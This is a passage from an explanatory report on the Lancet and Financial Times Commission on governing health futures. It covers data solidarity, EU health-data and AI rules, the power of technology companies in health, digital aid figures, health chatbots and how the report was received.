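Data solidarity has so far led to more guidance than law. In October 2025 Prainsack, Kickbusch and Magdalena Eitenberger launched a guide for policymakers, businesses and civil society groups at the European Health Forum Gastein, according to the University of Vienna's *New publication*. The 51-page guide, *Putting data solidarity into practice* (2025), is a joint publication of the university and DTH-Lab. Koesten and colleagues report interest in PLUTO from a non-profit in Kenya and from European public health bodies, but do not name a regulator that uses it. DTH-Lab has supported Prainsack's work on the tool, so the idea still depends heavily on the group that proposed it.

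The biggest opportunity in Europe was the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025 that governs, among other things, the reuse of health records for purposes such as research. In ICT&Health's *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025), Prainsack said that the regulation makes access easier, including for companies, but contains very little on sharing the commercial benefits. She suggested charging companies for access and putting the money into health funds. She also wanted a public value assessment for every reuse of health data, with PLUTO as a template, which would give the tool the consequences its developers say it lacks.

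Her criticism is fair about profits but less fair about how uses are judged. The regulation lists permitted purposes and bans others, including advertising and decisions about insurance terms. Each EU country must also have a body that decides on requests for data, and most of the rules on reuse are due to apply from March 2029. These bodies may be the nearest thing to the data institutions the commission wanted by 2030, although they are public authorities, not trusts or cooperatives run for patients.

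*Health data sovereignty* (Timmermann, Atenas and colleagues, 2026) cites criticism that patients' right to opt out of the reuse of their records gives them only an illusion of control, because a single refusal has little effect and the right has many exceptions. The commission warned of the same false expectations in 2021.

Progress has been slower beyond Europe. UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and Gill helped lead the preparations as the UN's technology envoy. The compact is not binding, and it left common principles for data governance to a working group. Transform Health, a coalition that Fondation Botnar funds, has drafted a model law on health data governance. The model law could spread common rules without a treaty, but only where parliaments adopt it.

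Governments missed the 2023 deadline. The World Health Assembly did not adopt the pandemic agreement until May 2025, and it left the system for sharing pathogen samples and genetic sequences to an annex that countries still had to negotiate. Even a finished annex would cover only a small part of the health data the commission had in mind. Technical standards for exchanging records have advanced further, but countries do not have to follow them. The taxonomy does not appear to exist. In August 2026, Timmermann and colleagues wrote that governments, institutions and academics still define both "health" and "data" ambiguously.

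## Rules for technology companies and AI in health, and the report's reception

Data solidarity depends on governments being able to charge companies, audit them and ban some of their practices. The Lancet and Financial Times Commission thought many governments were losing that ability as technology companies moved into health. The Commission proposed regulation, taxes and public investment to restore it.

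### How companies gain power in health

Kickbusch and colleagues listed eight companies that were expanding into health: Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Jio, Microsoft and Tencent. Their products included health records for phones, wearable devices, digital assistants and AI programs. Investors also put $14.1 billion of venture capital into American digital health companies in 2020, 72% more than in 2018, the previous record year.

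The main worry was that once a health system relied on such products, the companies providing them would gain influence over decisions that used to belong to public authorities. A company that runs a service collects data from it and can use the data to build services that a health ministry cannot match. Doctors and patients get used to these services, and replacing the company becomes expensive.

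During the Covid-19 pandemic, apps that used Bluetooth to warn people about contact with an infected person needed Apple and Google to make their phones work together. The companies' system did not let governments gather the contact data centrally, and in June 2020 the British government dropped its own centralised app in favour of their design. Many privacy experts preferred that design, but two firms had still decided a question of public health policy that voters might have expected ministers to decide.

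Kickbusch and colleagues opposed self-regulation by large companies because they expected the companies to write such imbalances into the rules. They called health an "ideal Trojan horse", presumably because people tell a doctor things they would not tell an advertiser. They also admitted that companies' attempts to gain this kind of power do not always succeed. Amazon closed Amazon Care, one of their examples of the industry's ambition, at the end of 2022, but it stayed in health care and two months later completed its purchase of One Medical, a chain of American clinics.

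Later research supports the diagnosis. Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2025), in *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine*, accept that the companies sometimes benefit public health, but warn that public bodies may get a poor return from partnerships with them or come to depend on them. *A scoping review and expert consensus on digital determinants of health* (2024) cites Meta as an example, describing it as a gatekeeper for the digital technologies it funds in Africa.

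### Law, tax and public money

Most of the commission's remedies concerned finance and competition ministries more than health ministries. It wanted stronger competition and data protection laws, better-equipped independent regulators, and more public participation in regulatory bodies, including by young people. It hoped governments would build on the EU's GDPR, a Californian privacy law, and two EU proposals, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

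Both proposals became law in 2022. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from combining a person's data across their services without consent, the kind of limit on data extraction that the Lancet and Financial Times Commission wanted. That commission can take little credit for it, because the European Commission published the proposal ten months before the report came out.

Traditional tax rules give a country little claim on the profits of a company with no offices there, even if the company earns money from its people, as when a Californian platform sells advertisements aimed at users in Kenya. Kickbusch and colleagues wanted governments to solve this together, and noted proposals to spend the revenue on health systems. More than 130 countries agreed an outline deal through the OECD in October 2021, the month the report appeared. But governments missed the June 2024 deadline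 for signing the treaty that would share out taxing rights, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Most of the largest platforms are American, so without the United States there is little for other countries to share. Several countries have their own taxes on digital companies, a patchwork the commission hoped to avoid.

The commission's ideas on public investment were more ambitious. Governments often pay for basic research and leave companies to turn it into products. Under the commission's "mission-oriented" approach, a government would choose a health goal, help pay for the later stages of development too, and share both the risks and the rewards. If it helped fund a tool for detecting tuberculosis, for example, it could take shares in the company, collect royalties or cap the price. A price cap would help patients directly. Shares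 might bring in more money, but they would also give the government a reason to want higher profits from a company it regulates.

The commission wanted every government to revise its research and innovation policies along these lines by 2023, while acting against the concentration of power in large technology companies. It set no measure of success, so it is hard to say which governments met the deadline.

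Open-source software offered a cheaper way to avoid dependence on one supplier. The commission's examples included DHIS2, a health information system, and OpenMRS, a patient records system. Tanzania and Rwanda had begun to roll out such tools. A ministry that uses open-source software can hire anyone to maintain it, but still has to pay for the maintenance.

### How much aid was digital

In many poorer countries, that money comes from foreign donors. Kickbusch and colleagues estimated how much of the G7 countries' aid involved digital technology, which they said nobody had analysed systematically before.

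The commission's analysis covered bilateral aid, which one country gives directly to another, in 2016–18. Donors describe each project in an OECD database. The analysis used machine learning to relabel the projects from these descriptions by whether they used digital technology, had a health goal and benefited young people.

Projects with any digital technology received $1.31 billion a year, or 1.4% of all the aid in the analysis. Health projects received $424 million of that, including $157 million for projects that benefited children and young people. Digital health made up less than 0.5% of all the aid.

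| Donor | Digital aid per year | Share of its bilateral aid | Digital health aid per year | Share of its bilateral health aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $683m | 2.2% | $283.8m | 3.2% |
| Germany | $196m | 0.8% | $2.1m | 0.4% |
| United Kingdom | $173m | 1.4% | $61.7m | 8.2% |
| Canada | $135m | 4.2% | $74.4m | 4.4% |
| Japan | $87m | 0.6% | $0.2m | 0.2% |
| France | $27m | 0.3% | $1.0m | 0.2% |
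| Italy | $13m | 0.5% | $0.5m | 0.2% |

Kickbusch and colleagues thought these figures were probably too low because of limits in the data and the method. Donors write the descriptions themselves, and a donor that gives tablets to midwives might mention only maternal health. The analysis may also inflate the figures, since it seems to count a project's whole budget even if digital technology is a small part of it.

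A low share does not prove that donors should spend more. The commission repeated WHO's earlier warning about short-lived digital projects that start without good evidence and may take money from better approaches that need no technology. It wanted governments to improve their digital health strategies by 2025, with costed investment plans, and donors to support those plans. This seems the right order, because extra money without a national plan could pay for more unconnected apps. But external consultants write many of these strategies, so a plan may not show what a government wants.

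The United States gave two-thirds of the G7's digital health aid. Its aid agency, USAID, was also the only one with a published strategy for digital health. The US government closed USAID in July 2025 and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department.

### What the commission asked of health AI

The commission said less about rules for AI than about data. It favoured algorithmic impact assessments, which are meant to identify the harm a system might do and the people it might affect. These go beyond data protection, because a developer can handle data lawfully and still produce a tool that treats patients unfairly. Genetic databases, for instance, include too few people from Africa and India, so a tool built on them may work less well for patients from those places.

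Kickbusch and colleagues also wanted stronger requirements on explainability, fairness, patient safety and validation. Explainability means people can understand how a system reached its result. Validation means checking that the system works for its intended use. For example, a model might identify the patients most likely to have a heart attack but be no help in choosing a drug to prevent one.

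As a basis for national rules, they suggested six ethical principles that WHO had published in June 2021:

- protect people's autonomy;
- promote well-being, safety and the public interest;
- make AI transparent and explainable;
- make sure that someone is responsible for it;
- include everyone fairly;
- keep AI responsive and sustainable.

Kickbusch and colleagues acknowledged that WHO's principles mostly restated existing ideas. A 2019 review had already found 84 documents with principles or guidelines for AI. WHO's list had the advantage of dealing specifically with health, but enforceable rules were scarcer than principles.

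The commission asked all governments to promote strong transparency and accountability requirements for health AI by 2025. It also asked them to run large programmes to teach the public digital health skills, and permanent ones to train health workers, by 2030. The 2025 deadline was optimistic, as only one of the ten African strategies the commission reviewed, Tanzania's, included a commitment to explore emerging technologies such as AI.

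### The EU's rules in 2026

The EU has gone further than most governments in regulating AI. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts strict duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Makers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These duties cover much of what the Lancet and Financial Times Commission wanted.

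Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and according to the law firm Cooley, the date for AI in medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency or helps to set health insurance prices. Stand-alone systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament said the delay was needed so that technical standards and support would be ready first.

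Patients have some protection in the meantime, since EU device law already requires manufacturers to show that their products are safe and perform as claimed. But the AI Act may add little to that protection. The amendments kept AI medical devices in the high-risk category, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, but the European Commission had already proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for them. *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, by the certification company DQS, describes a plan by the European Commission's health department to remove these devices from the high-risk rules entirely, unless it later decides to put them back.

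A single set of rules would be easier for small manufacturers. However, device law has no specific requirements on biased training data, so the change could undermine the commission's demand for fairness more than its other demands.

### Health advice from chatbots

Kickbusch and colleagues mentioned digital assistants and "health bots", but they did not foresee general-purpose chatbots that answer medical questions as well as questions on other subjects. OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 months after the report came out. In January 2026 the company said that more than 230 million people a week asked the chatbot about health and wellness.

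Under EU law, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose for which the company offers it. Software sold to diagnose skin cancer is a medical device, but a general assistant usually isn't, even if millions of people show it pictures of their moles. Such an assistant therefore avoids the high-risk rules for devices, although the AI Act has separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. Orrick notes that the 2026 amendments make the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These systems should include the best-known chatbots.

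In January 2024, WHO published non-binding guidance on the models behind these chatbots, with more than 40 recommendations. It advised governments to assign a regulator to assess and approve models for health care, and to require independent audits after large-scale release. The guidance still builds on the six principles from 2021 that the commission used as its starting point.

Validation is harder for a chatbot than for a scanner because the result depends on the conversation. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models from 2024 named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods.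 Newer models are far more capable, but testing a model alone could still miss what happens when a person leaves out a symptom. The commission's demand for validation in actual use therefore applies to chatbots at least as well as to the tools it had in mind.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Much of the case for regulation rests on the commission's argument that governments should take precautions before proof is complete. Kickbusch and colleagues noted that evidence on the wider social harms of digital technology came mostly from the social sciences rather than medicine.

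While governments wait for proof, ministries and companies build systems that become harder to change each year, and slow effects on children could take a decade to show up in research. Companies also hold much of the data that outside researchers need, so a government that insisted on proof before acting would reward companies for withholding it.

But precaution can also do harm, especially where people have little health care. In a district without a doctor, an imperfect diagnostic app may be much better than nothing. Complicated rules also favour companies with large legal departments, so they could strengthen the firms the commission wanted to restrain. The commission also applied its caution unevenly. It wanted everyone online by 2030, without waiting to learn how much being online harms young people.

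Precautionary rules work best when they produce evidence, as requirements for trials before release, independent audits and injury reports do. Regulators can relax these rules if the danger turns out to be small. Bans are harder to justify on thin evidence because they keep people from learning much about the product. Kickbusch and colleagues did not say how much evidence is needed to tighten or lift a rule, so regulators who followed their advice would have to decide for themselves.

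### How people received the report

Some of the warmest praise came from The Lancet, which had convened the commission. In *Can digital technologies improve health?* (2021), the journal's editors called the report "an optimistic vision of the potential alternatives" as well as an account of present harms. They agreed that technology would not bring fair benefits without "a fundamental redistribution of power and agency", and did not criticise any of the recommendations. The journal published a linked comment on the report the same day.

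The editors of a sister journal, The Lancet Digital Health, asked in *Digital technologies* (2021) how public purpose could win when companies had "such a large and vested interest in health data". The commission's remedies are only a partial answer, since most require governments to confront companies they increasingly depend on.

Press coverage mostly repeated what the organisers had said. The press release, the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Our future health depends on radical change in approach to digital technologies* (2021), quoted both co-chairs, four other commissioners and the Lancet editorial. Jercich's *Commission urges 'data solidarity' to balance public health, individual rights* also relied on the report and the editorial, and its one outside expert was discussing the pandemic, not the report. Healthcare IT News' *Prioritise digital healthcare from early life, says Lancet report*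 added a quotation from Ran Balicer, a commissioner. Future Care Capital, a British charity, repeated the press release's phrase "radical rethink" in *A radical rethink is required on digital health technologies, report argues* (2021).

The Transform Health coalition welcomed the report and backed its recommendations on closing the digital divide. Fondation Botnar, which funds the coalition and helped pay for the commission, echoed the call for governments and technology companies to protect young people online.

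Some scholars have used the report as a statement of principles. *Digital health*, a 2023 article, summarised its recommendations with approval but called it a "thought piece". That seems fair, since much of the report sets out values and goals rather than testing policies. Wong (2022) presented the findings to other public health researchers in *Making the case for the governance of (digital public) health futures*, but he worked for the commission's secretariat. Research on digital determinants of health has grown since 2021, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the report.

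Independent criticism of the report as a whole is very scarce. *Global Health 2050*, the report of another Lancet commission, on investing in health, drew more criticism. In a letter, *Reflections on the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health's Global Health 2050*, critics objected that it had changed earlier goals and deadlines without good reason and took too technocratic an approach to primary care. Watkins, Chang and colleagues (2025) published a reply under the same title. There appears to have been no similar exchange about the report on governing health futures.

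The lack of criticism may have had causes other than agreement. *Global Health 2050* proposed halving premature deaths, a target that critics could compare with actual trends. The commission on governing health futures mostly asked governments for better strategies and stronger rules, and such general requests are harder to dispute. Many likely critics had also taken part as commissioners, reviewers or guests at its consultations. Technology companies had little reason to attack recommendations that no government had to follow.
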